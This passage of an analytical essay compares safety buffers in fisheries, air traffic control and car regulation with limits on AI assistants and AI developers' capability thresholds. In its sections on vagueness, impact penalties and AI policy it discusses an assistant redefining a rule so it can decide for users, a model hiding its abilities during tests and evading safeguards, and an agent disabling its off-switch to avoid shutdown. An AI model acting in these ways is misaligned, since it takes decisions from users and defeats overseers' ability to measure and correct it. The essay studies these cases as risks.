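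In June 2024 the fisheries minister ended the moratorium and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000 in the small fishery that had continued during the closure. That spring's assessment had put the stock only slightly above the new limit, with little growth since about 2016. The Canadian Press later reported, from internal documents, that department officials had advised the minister to keep the moratorium. For 2025 the government raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes. Critics, including the conservation group Oceana Canada, objected mainly to these decisions.

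A catch of 18,000 tonnes is less than 6 per cent of a stock at the new limit, so the reopening was hardly reckless in its first year. However, under the ICES formula, a limit of 315,000 tonnes and an assessment error of 20 per cent give a precautionary level of about 438,000 tonnes, and a stock just over the limit is still well inside the buffer between the two. The revision gave good reasons for moving the limit, but no reason to think that a stock barely above it could safely be fished harder.

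Mackerel went through a similar revision in 2025 with the opposite result. ICES changed its assumptions about how many fish die of natural causes, and its estimates of the stock rose. Sigurjón Thórðarson, an Icelandic MP and biologist, concluded that fleets had never overfished mackerel and could have caught up to 1.4 million tonnes more at its peak (Quentin, 2026, *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished*). But the same change also raised the limit, which the new stock estimate has to be compared with, and mackerel ended up below it. Researchers quoted by FiskerForum agreed that there had probably been more mackerel in the past than scientists had thought, but said the new model also showed much weaker recruitment over the last ten years than in the five before, and that this was the main reason for the decline.

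### Blaming the pilots at Dallas-Fort Worth

A facility can also improve its safety record by changing how it classifies incidents. In American air traffic control, an "operational error" occurs when a controller lets two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. If a pilot causes the problem by not following an instruction, it is a "pilot deviation" and does not count against the facility.

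In 2008 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that managers at the radar facility handling approaches to Dallas-Fort Worth had intentionally misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007. The managers had recorded them as pilot deviations or as no event at all, when 52 were operational errors and 10 were lesser controller mistakes. Anne Whiteman, a controller at the facility, had reported the practice.

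A few years earlier, the inspector general had already confirmed Whiteman's complaint that the facility was under-reporting errors, partly because managers did not replay the radar recordings when they investigated. The FAA promised closer scrutiny. Once errors became harder to overlook, the managers kept them out of the count by blaming pilots instead.

The aircraft in these cases were just as close together whatever was recorded on the form. Anyone using the facility's error count to judge whether the separation minimum was adequate would have got the wrong answer. The inspector general's findings pushed the FAA towards software that detects lost separation directly from radar data. With such software, managers no longer control whether an incident is detected, but somebody still has to decide who was at fault. An AI developer would face the same problem if the team that built an agent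 also decided whether the agent or the user caused an overstep.

### Japanese cars and the extra kilogram

Companies can game a threshold without falsifying anything. Japan's fuel economy standards for 2010 sorted cars into classes by weight and set an easier target for each heavier class. A car of 1,265 kilograms had a target of 16.0 kilometres per litre. One more kilogram lowered the target by 19 per cent, to 13.0.

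In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) plotted the number of car models at each weight and found that the counts jumped just above the class boundaries. To estimate how many models had been made heavier, they fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the boundaries and compared it with the actual counts. If the curve predicts 100 models in a narrow band just above a boundary and there are 160, about 60 have probably come from lighter weights. Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10 per cent of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average.

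The cars weighed what their makers reported and met the rules, but the extra weight worked against the rules' purpose because heavier cars burn more fuel. A smoothly sloping standard would have removed the clusters but still rewarded added weight. Gaming can therefore occur without clustering, although clustering is good evidence of it.

The method also needs many cases. Ito and Sallee could compare thousands of vehicles, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Comparing scores across so few models would not reveal that a developer had tuned one to score just below a capability threshold. A regulator would have to examine the model itself, for example by checking whether it did much better on similar questions that the developer had not seen.

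### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

Limits sometimes have to change. A manager who never accepted a revision would still be using the northern cod limit based on the short record, or the 2,000-foot vertical separation between aircraft that better altimeters made unnecessary. But the people who gain from a looser limit will always have arguments for it, so outsiders need a way to judge a revision without redoing the science.

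People judging a proposed change to a limit can start by asking who proposed it. An interested party may well be right, but its influence over which limits get reviewed can bias the outcome even when every review is honest. Suppose five limits are too strict and five are too loose, and the industry asks for reviews of only the strict ones. Impartial scientists correctly loosen all five, but the limits as a whole are now too loose because the other five were not reviewed. Reviewing every limit on a fixed schedule avoids this.

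It also matters whether the method was settled before anyone knew the answer. A request described in ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules (HCRs)* (2026) does fairly well by this standard. In June 2026 five governments asked ICES to test rules that would keep some mackerel fishing open even when the stock was below the limit. Three months before the new assessment appeared, they specified the minimum fishing rates to test, from 0 to 0.1, and the results to report. They also asked for simulations that assumed recruitment would stay low, which counts against their own case. One weakness is that the governments supplied the experts who would run the simulations, though an ICES group was to review the work and include only the options it found precautionary.

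The direction of past revisions can also help show whether a limit is being gamed. If new evidence were as likely to tighten a limit as to loosen it, five loosenings in a row would happen by chance only once in 32 times. The 2025 mackerel revision gives little cause for suspicion, since a change that might have pleased the industry led to a 70 per cent cut in the advised catch. But one-sided revisions can be legitimate, because better measurement usually justifies a narrower buffer, and where knowledge is improving quickly most changes may go the same way. The authority should then be able to point to the measurements, as aviation regulators could when they halved the vertical separation between aircraft.

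The last check is whether the response rule changed at the same time as the limit. The mackerel request openly seeks a gentler response below an unchanged limit, so ICES can compare the new rule with the old one on the same stock. For northern cod, the limit moved in 2023, and the government then raised the quota twice in two years. Under Canada's default rule, fishing increases gradually from zero at the limit, so a stock 10 per cent above it could be fished at only a tenth of the full rate. Without such a formula, outsiders could not tell how much of the quota increase came from the new science and how much from the minister's preferences. They would have the same difficulty if an AI company raised a capability threshold and weakened the safeguards above it in a single policy update.

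## Limits with no sharp edge and no agreed scale

ICES had given its advice on mackerel catches in tonnes, so the ministers who set quotas above it knew what limit they were exceeding. Nobody can state the limit as plainly for an AI assistant that must not override a user's decision, because "override" is vague and no agreed scale measures how close the assistant's advice comes to it.

### One small step at a time

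Suppose such a scale existed and measured the share of a decision that a user keeps, from 200 points when the user decides alone to 0 when the assistant decides everything. At 200, the decision is clearly the user's own. Losing one point surely can't change that, so the decision is still the user's own at 199. Repeating this reasoning down to 0 leads to the absurd conclusion that the decision is the user's own even when the assistant decides everything.

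This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the first version to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. If one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either. The entry quotes a modern version about a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make. People who gradually move into a buffer can reason the same way, because each step looks too small to matter.

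The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that one of the steps is false. On his theory, there is a last point at which the decision is still the user's own, and the way people use the words fixes where it is. Nobody can find that point, because nobody can survey every use or work out how use determines meaning. Vagueness is therefore a kind of ignorance. Even the theory's supporters grant that it is hard to believe, but it preserves ordinary logic. It would also suit anyone designing a buffer, since the limit would be a definite point in an unknown place. But unlike a fisheries scientist, the designer could never narrow down the place by collecting more data.

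### Knowing that a case is safe

According to Williamson's theory, people cannot know which side of the line a close case is on, because even a correct judgment would be right by luck. Suppose scores above 100 are safe and even a careful judge cannot tell apart cases within 5 points of each other. A judge who calls a score of 102 safe is right, but would also have called 98 safe and been wrong, so the judge does not know that 102 is safe. Under Williamson's *margin-for-error principle*, one knows that a case is safe only if closely similar cases are safe too. With a margin of 5 points, a judge can know that a case is safe only if it scores 105 or more.

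The same reasoning applies to knowledge itself. At 107 the judge knows that the case is safe, but cannot tell it apart from a case at 103, where nobody would know. Knowing that one knows therefore starts at 110, and the next level starts at 115. In general, $n$ levels of knowledge need a score of at least

$$100 + 5n.$$

A score of 132 supports six levels but not a seventh, and no finite score supports them all.

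Institutions do stack such levels. If a company must know that its assistant is safe, an auditor must know that the company knows, and a regulator must know that the auditor knows, then with equal margins for all three, the outer edge belongs at 115. An auditor who could distinguish cases 2 points apart would need a smaller margin. The extra distance only adds assurance, since conduct at 105 is just as safe as conduct at 115.

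Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the principle does not cover every case. It assumes that the judge could easily have faced a slightly different case, which is sometimes false. A driver who has only ever had one lorry, 3.9 metres high, could not easily have arrived in a taller one, so a correct judgement by eye that it fits under a 4-metre bridge may be more than luck. This exception is of little help to an AI assistant's designer, because conversations vary all the time.

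### The border has no sharp border

The doubtful cases around a vague limit have no sharp boundary either, which makes it hard to mark them off and stay out of them. Twilight, for instance, lies between day and night, but it doesn't begin at a particular second, so some moments are borderline cases of twilight. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that it defeats attempts to avoid a sharp line between true and false by putting a "buffer zone" between them. The zone needs edges of its own, and adding more zones only delays the problem.

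A safety buffer seems open to the same regress. Suppose a designer wants the assistant to avoid every case in which it might be overriding the user. It is unclear where those cases begin, so the designer adds a margin, but then it is unclear where the margin should begin. If each round of doubt adds 5 points, the total margin grows without limit. But the total would never exceed 10 points if each round added half as much as the one before (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on). Whether real doubts shrink like this is unclear, but the constant margin was only an assumption of the example.

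Some philosophers deny the regress. Crispin Wright rejects higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and Diana Raffman observes that ordinary speakers do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people also avoid saying "a million million" because it is confusing, but it is still a number. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that the critics confuse two kinds of borderline borderline case, and that their paradoxes disappear when the two are separated.

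Philosophers also dispute whether the levels could end. Williamson argued in 1999 that a sentence vague at both of the first two levels is vague at every level. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* calls this argument unpersuasive. If vagueness can stop after the third level, three margins would be enough.

### Choosing a line anyway

A designer can write a rule without settling any of this. The designer chooses the outer edge, which can be sharp even if the limit behind it is vague. "Child" has no exact upper age, but a law can set one at eighteen. Someone who openly departs from ordinary usage in this way no longer has to defend the cut-off as the word's true meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people instead judge it by whether it is simple, fruitful and reasonably close to existing usage. Fisheries managers likewise choose how much decline to count as impairment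 when a stock has no breakpoint.

The reply is that it remains vague whether the outer edge lies far enough out. Suppose a ferry operator admits no more than 300 passengers. If the ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" with 300 aboard, the operator does not know that it is seaworthy, even though the limit is exact and easy to check.

This is correct, but it is a minor problem where there are many clear cases. People know that noon is day without knowing when twilight begins, and the same ferry may be clearly seaworthy with 150 passengers. The designer needs only one clearly safe place for the line, although the extra distance means that the rule forbids some useful things. That loss becomes too great when most of the useful conduct lies close to the limit. For example, an assistant that never mentioned the drawbacks of any option would be hard to accuse of steering anyone, but it would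 not help a user who is deciding whether to leave a job.

Supervaluationists, who hold a rival theory of vagueness, suggest a more systematic way to place the line. They think people have left the meaning of a vague word partly undecided, so there are many admissible ways to make it precise. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of these sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. A buffer that follows the same rule would allow only conduct that is safe on every admissible sharpening.

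For example, an assistant that drafts a resignation letter might count as overriding the user if the user had not yet stated a choice, if the assistant had left out the case for staying, or if it sent the letter itself. A cautious assistant avoids all three. On the imaginary scale, if the admissible sharpenings put the limit anywhere from 90 to 110 points, the designer sets the outer edge at 110. Williamson's margin instead covers the judge's inability to tell similar cases apart. A designer worried about both problems would add that margin and choose 115.

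The strictest admissible reading always sets the rule, and the weak point is that "admissible" is itself vague. Somebody will argue that any suggestion from a machine interferes with a person's decision, and if that reading is admissible, the assistant cannot advise at all.

A statistical version is less strict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes a model in which the threshold for calling a man tall varies around 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. A height of about 188 centimetres exceeds 95 per cent of these thresholds, since $180 + 1.645 \times 5 \approx 188$. No height exceeds them all, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. A designer could likewise survey users about what counts as overriding a decision and choose what share of their answers to cover. If the designer covers 95 per cent, the remaining users are those with a stricter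 view of their own autonomy. Their answers are not measurement errors, and they may well be entitled to that view.

### A limit without a unit

All of these methods need a scale. The sorites paradox does too, because it depends on cases ordered along a single dimension that determines whether a word applies. Height is that dimension for "tall", but "overriding someone's decision" has none.

A white paper from the University of York contrasts an aircraft's stall margin with a language model's output. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight has a margin of 30 knots at 130. Test pilots can measure the stalling speed, the margin shrinks steadily as the aircraft slows, and a warning can sound at 107 knots.

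The amount of text an assistant changes does not determine how close it comes to a limit. Changing "you could resign" to "you should resign" replaces only one word but brings the assistant closer to deciding for the user, while adding 500 words of fair comparison might not. There is also no common scale for comparing leaving out an option, pressing too hard and sending a letter unasked, but researchers have proposed several quantities that might serve as one.

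### Information flow across a blanket

Critch's account of boundaries as Markov blankets comes with a measure in bits. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines *infiltration* as

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

At time $t$, $V_t$ is a person's internal state, $A_t$ and $P_t$ are the active and passive parts of the boundary, and $E_t$ is the environment. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the moments, for instance by averaging them. Infiltration is how much better an observer who already knows everything about the person's thoughts, actions and senses could predict their next thoughts and actions by also looking at the rest of the world. It is zero if the world affects the person only through the senses. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov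 blankets* proposes defining a boundary violation as infiltration of a human being.

The measure misses manipulation that comes through the senses. Suppose an assistant flips a coin, tells the user on screen to resign or to stay, and the user always obeys. The coin determines the user's choice, but the user's eyes have already picked up the result, so looking at the coin adds no information about that choice and infiltration is zero. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that knowing a hijacker can only come in through the expected channel doesn't help much. Counting information from the senses as well would give 1 bit for the coin, but it could also give 1 bit for a truthful answer about whether the last train has left.

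The measure also fails to detect a constant intrusion, because something that never varies carries no information. For example, a device that bypassed the senses and pushed a user towards resigning with the same force at every moment would register zero bits. Airborne viruses do count as leakage, but a harmless virus could score as high as a deadly one.

Someone also has to say which parts of the world make up the person. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat that a fixed blanket cannot follow an agent whose path depends on what it meets. A modeller can label the agent in advance, but then no longer needs the blanket to find it. After another researcher objected, Demski accepted that a blanket could consist of quantities that travel with the agent, such as its skin temperature, but doubted that these would preserve the input-output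 distinction Critch relies on. Even a successful search for blankets would find things that need no protection. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* notes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, which generally outlast those of living beings.

### Agreement with a person's own way of deciding

Critch uses a *decision rule* to separate violations from crossings that a living system accepts. The rule predicts the system's next thoughts and actions from its present thoughts, actions and senses. A crossing respects the system if it follows that rule. Critch also measures how badly the rule describes the system's actual behavior, for example by the extra surprise of someone who relies on the rule to predict it.

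Suppose a user's decision rule gives a 10 per cent chance of resigning. If an outside force makes the user resign for certain, the error is $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 bits. If it makes the user stay for certain, the error is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits. Forcing people to do what they would probably have done anyway therefore produces little error, even though it takes the decision away from them just as completely.

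Choosing the rule is harder still. Many people trust a confident, flattering adviser. If that tendency is part of the user's decision rule, an assistant that exploits it acts in accordance with the rule and the error is zero. A designer could use a narrower rule that leaves out such weaknesses, but then an honest argument that changes the user's outlook may count as a violation, because the user no longer behaves as the rule predicts. Critch left the choice of rule open. Making that choice requires deciding which of a person's habits belong to their own way of deciding, and anyone who could do that would have little need for the measure.

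### Impact penalties

Other researchers have tried to limit how much an agent changes, wherever the boundaries lie. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives an agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

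Here $s$ is the agent's situation, $a$ is an action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is the most reward the agent could still collect for extra goal $i$. Because the size of these rewards is arbitrary, the designer divides the penalty by a scale, such as the total the agent could collect after doing nothing, then multiplies the result by a number $\lambda$ and subtracts the product from the task reward. A larger $\lambda$ roughly corresponds to a stronger suspicion that the task reward is wrong.

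Suppose a robot that does nothing could still collect 10 for one extra goal and 6 for another. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could collect 7 and 8 instead. The changes add up to $3 + 2 = 5$, and dividing by the original total of 16 gives a penalty of 0.31. With a $\lambda$ of 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses 0.21 from a task reward of 1. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes shutdown gains options, and designers want to discourage it from escaping.

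In five small simulated worlds, an agent that planned ahead with this penalty avoided every side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the five tests. In the crate test, as few as five random goals were enough.

A simpler version of the penalty failed badly in a test where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose an extra goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with each step worth 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250 relative to shutdown. But the simple penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step. After waiting, the agent could still disable the switch next, which is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing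 forecasts several steps ahead.

The verdict also depends on the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect methods typically measure change from a state in which the agent takes no action. That state can be defined in several ways. One agent used the starting state of the world as its baseline and stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone. Another, whose baseline was a world in which it had never acted, rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break. Turner and colleagues preferred to compare acting with not acting at each step. Even this baseline is unclear for an assistant, because a user who asks for advice and gets silence may take the silence to mean something.

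The penalty protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, and this is its most serious gap as a boundary constraint. An assistant that sends a user's resignation letter may still be able to do everything it could do before, in which case its penalty is close to zero even though the user has lost a job. A designer could add goals that depend on the user's situation, but would have to know which ones matter, and random goals were attractive because they didn't require that knowledge.

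A penalty also allows any impact that a large enough reward outweighs, whereas a boundary constraint is meant to forbid. If the reward for a task is ten times as large, the agent will accept ten times the impact unless the designer raises $\lambda$ too. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* avoids this by applying the constraint first, so the agent may pursue its own objective only among actions whose effects on the person concerned are acceptable.

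*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly examined the side effects of language-model agents in tests. In one method, a language model imitates the agent's real tools so that risky actions do no damage. Some newer guards work while the agent is running, either by giving each use of a tool only the permissions it needs or by blocking actions that are hard to reverse. Permissions are cruder than bits or attainable utility, but a designer can check them. A rule that no email leaves the user's account without confirmation has a sharp edge and needs no scale, but it doesn't limit what the assistant says to get the confirmation.

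### Redrawing the line

An actor that wants more freedom to act can sometimes redefine a vague limit instead of breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man would decapitate him. No investigation can settle this question. A speaker could declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", which would make the answer yes but change what the question means. Listeners may not notice the change, because the speaker appears only to be applying a word everybody knows.

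An assistant with a rule against deciding for users could do the same by defining the decision as the moment the user presses "send". Under that definition, it could pick the option, write the letter and urge the user to hurry without breaking the rule. The managers at Dallas-Fort Worth relabelled incidents too, but the radar recordings still showed how far apart the aircraft had been, so inspectors could correct the count. Transcripts would show what the assistant had said, but reviewers would still have to argue about whether that counted as deciding for the user.

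The line can also move without announcement. If usage fixes the meaning of a vague word, as Williamson thinks, then new habits can shift that meaning. Once most people let assistants choose for them, "deciding for someone" may come to cover only more extreme cases. In the philosopher Delia Graff Fara's related theory, the line moves with the speaker's interests. If so, a developer whose product earns money by finishing tasks is a poor judge of where help ends.

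Critch hopes that boundaries will resist this because different observers can measure the same flow of information. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* called the boundary between an agent and its environment "a subjective line that we draw in the sand". The post's writer replied that the boundary is not straightforwardly subjective. For a person's decisions, the commenter seems closer to right so far. Observers may agree on the number of bits, but only after somebody has chosen which variables to measure. The other measures need a similar choice of decision rule or baseline, and an interested party can use any of these choices to redraw the line.

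Designers can at least make it easier to see when a limit has been redrawn. Before releasing an assistant, they could publish a list of sample cases with verdicts. For example, the list might say that sending a letter unasked is a violation but listing the drawbacks of resigning is not. Someone outside the company could then apply any new reading of the rule to the old cases. A reading that reverses a verdict changes the rule. This check works only for cases like those on the list, and a system that searches for loopholes would look for them in cases the list doesn't cover.

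## Safety margins already written into AI policy

Most safety margins in existing AI policies apply to capability thresholds, not to limits on how an assistant treats its users. Developers can at least test and score what a model can do, but estimating from those scores how far it is from being dangerous has proved much harder.

### Safety reserves in machine learning

The borrowing from safety engineering began before chatbots. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney of IBM took up four strategies that Hansson and a colleague had identified in engineering practice. One was the *safety reserve*, which covers both safety factors and safety margins. Varshney was thinking of systems that learn to make predictions from data, such as a model that decides who gets a loan. The designer doesn't know exactly what conditions the model will meet in use. Let $\theta$ stand for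 those conditions, $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected harm from model $h$ under them, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the least harm that any model could achieve if the designer knew $\theta$. The designer then looks for a model that keeps one of these quantities small:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta\,\big[R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big].$$

The ratio of a model's error rate to the lowest achievable rate corresponds to a safety factor, and the difference between the two rates corresponds to a safety margin. Suppose the best possible loan model would misjudge 2 per cent of applicants in a boom and 6 per cent in a recession. Model A misjudges 2 per cent in a boom and 12 per cent in a recession, while model B misjudges 3 and 7 per cent. At worst, A makes twice as many mistakes as the best possible model, and B makes one and a half times as many. A cautious designer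 picks B and accepts slightly more mistakes in a boom.

The method protects only against conditions that the designer thought to include in $\theta$. It deals with bad environments a model may meet, but later AI policies also had to deal with the possibility that a model's own abilities might be dangerous.

### Testing every 4x, with room for 6x

The clearest numerical buffer is in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

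Developers train models in large steps and serious tests take time, so it is difficult to stop just short of a level. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, and measured how early in *effective compute*. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without those improvements. If a new method gets from one unit of compute what used to take three, the effective compute is three units. Anthropic suggested estimating it from the model's abilities, for example from its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

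The policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Let $T$ be the effective compute at which the tests trigger, so that the limit is at $6T$. A model tested just below $T$ passes, and its next test comes just below $4T$. At that point a factor of 1.5 remains:

$$4 \text{ (between tests)} \times 1.5 \text{ (while testing)} = 6.$$

Training can continue during the second round of tests. If a run uses computing power at a constant rate and takes 30 days to get from $T$ to $4T$, it will take another 20 days to reach $6T$. With a threefold buffer, the model could have passed the limit before the second round began.

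This calculation makes no allowance for tests that underestimate the model. If evaluators draw out so little of a model's ability that it appears to have half its real effective compute, the tests trigger at $2T$ instead of $T$. The buffer then shrinks to a factor of three, which is less than the interval between tests. Anthropic tried to limit such errors separately by counting abilities that somebody could add to a model for less than 1 per cent of its training cost, and by repeating the tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

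The rule also assumed that dangerous abilities would grow gradually enough with compute for a sixfold margin to give useful warning. If a model could suddenly do at $3T$ what the company had expected at $6T$, the test at $T$ would show nothing unusual and the test at $4T$ would come too late. To place the trigger at a sixth of the limit, somebody also had to predict which test results come before a dangerous ability that no model had yet shown.

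Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, objected in October 2023 that such policies don't state how much risk is acceptable, a standard step in other industries. The objection fits the 6x buffer, which had no counterpart to aviation's target level of safety. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies that month as a workable kind of pause, since they set out in advance what would make a developer stop and what would let it resume. That defence depends on developers keeping those conditions in place.

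### What happened to the 6x buffer

Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted 13 months. In an October 2024 review, included in its online version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. Staff could not confidently predict the buffer's size with the company's techniques, so they had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

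The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests had also finished three days late. The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six so that evaluators would not have to rush. It kept a fourfold rise in effective compute as one reason to run full tests, but called only for an informal forecast of how far a model might improve before the next round.

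Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a burden of proof instead of a margin of fixed width. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on this basis. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

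This kind of buffer needs no unit of measurement, and it widens automatically as evaluators become less certain. Its weakness is that someone must judge when a danger has been ruled out. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had already promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

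Anthropic also changed the response rule. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The list had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, but loosening a safeguard days before it takes effect invites suspicion, as does any change to a limit by the party it binds.

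Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in version 3.0, released in late February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the entire industry, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, a difficulty also faced by the countries that share the mackerel stock. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It has also adopted commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. An April update made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit, though this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

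The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, still current in December, contains thresholds but no general numerical buffer around them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it publishes Risk Reports, some of which outside experts review. For automated research, Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible. These would form an outer boundary, but the policy does not set them.

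A fixed buffer could be too small if automated research doubled the rate of AI progress, a threshold that Anthropic's July policy treats as dangerously fast. In the company's example, effective compute grows by a factor of 9 in a year at the normal rate and 81 at the doubled rate. Over six months, it would grow by a factor of 3 at the normal rate, well within a sixfold buffer, but by 9 at the doubled rate, so a model could cross the entire buffer between two scheduled tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

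There is a case for dropping a number that nobody could verify, because a sixfold buffer that existed only on paper could have misled people, as the factor of 2.0 for Space Shuttle payloads did. But Anthropic could find and report its own shortfall because the policy named a figure and a deadline. It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise to argue strongly.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

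European rules require a margin but leave its size open. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, they may go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable.

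Under the Commission's text, the margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the sources of risk, since a model may, for example, improve after its assessment. The second is about the assessment, which may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. The third is about safeguards, which people may bypass or disable. Anthropic's 6x margin dealt almost entirely with the first.

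The Code gives no method for combining the three. Suppose a developer allows a factor of 2 for later improvement, 1.5 for weak testing and 1.3 for failing safeguards. A toxicologist would multiply them, which gives 3.9. A statistician who thought the errors were independent might instead combine their logarithms:

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 1.5)^2+(\ln 1.3)^2} \approx 2.3.$$

Two developers with identical estimates could therefore adopt margins of 3.9 and 2.3, and both could say they had followed Measure 4.1. The larger figure is easier to defend if the errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that detects a test and hides its ability may also be good at evading the safeguards.

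Signatories already had partial versions of such a margin when the Code appeared. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early-warning tests were meant to leave a buffer before a model reached a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these warnings for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. OpenAI's precaution was based on uncertainty instead of a buffer before a threshold. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where the law requires more than its own policy covers.

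None of these practices puts a number on each of the three uncertainties. A regulator who set the numbers now might entrench a guess, much as the three-mile radar minimum stayed in use after any record of its reasons was lost. Without numbers, though, nobody outside the company can show that a margin is too small. The Commission could let each signatory choose the size of its margin but require it to publish the number and the data behind it. The Code mentions one source of such data, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Ralston and colleagues used the same kind of data to measure the uncertainty of fish stock estimates.

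### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets two lines for each danger. The *red line* marks an intolerable level of risk, and the *yellow line* is an early warning before it. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine precautions and continued monitoring. Between the lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model. Beyond the red line, the developer must stop development or release.

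In the Chinese framework, the yellow line marks the outer edge of the safety buffer and the red line marks the limit. Anthropic's 2023 policy required training to halt if a model reached the outer edge of its buffer before the next level's safeguards were in place. The Chinese framework first tightens the rules and stops work later, as a harvest control rule does with fishing. This milder first response makes it less disruptive to set the yellow line far from the red line.

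A companion report applied the lines to recent models from several developers. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the evaluators could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical dangers.

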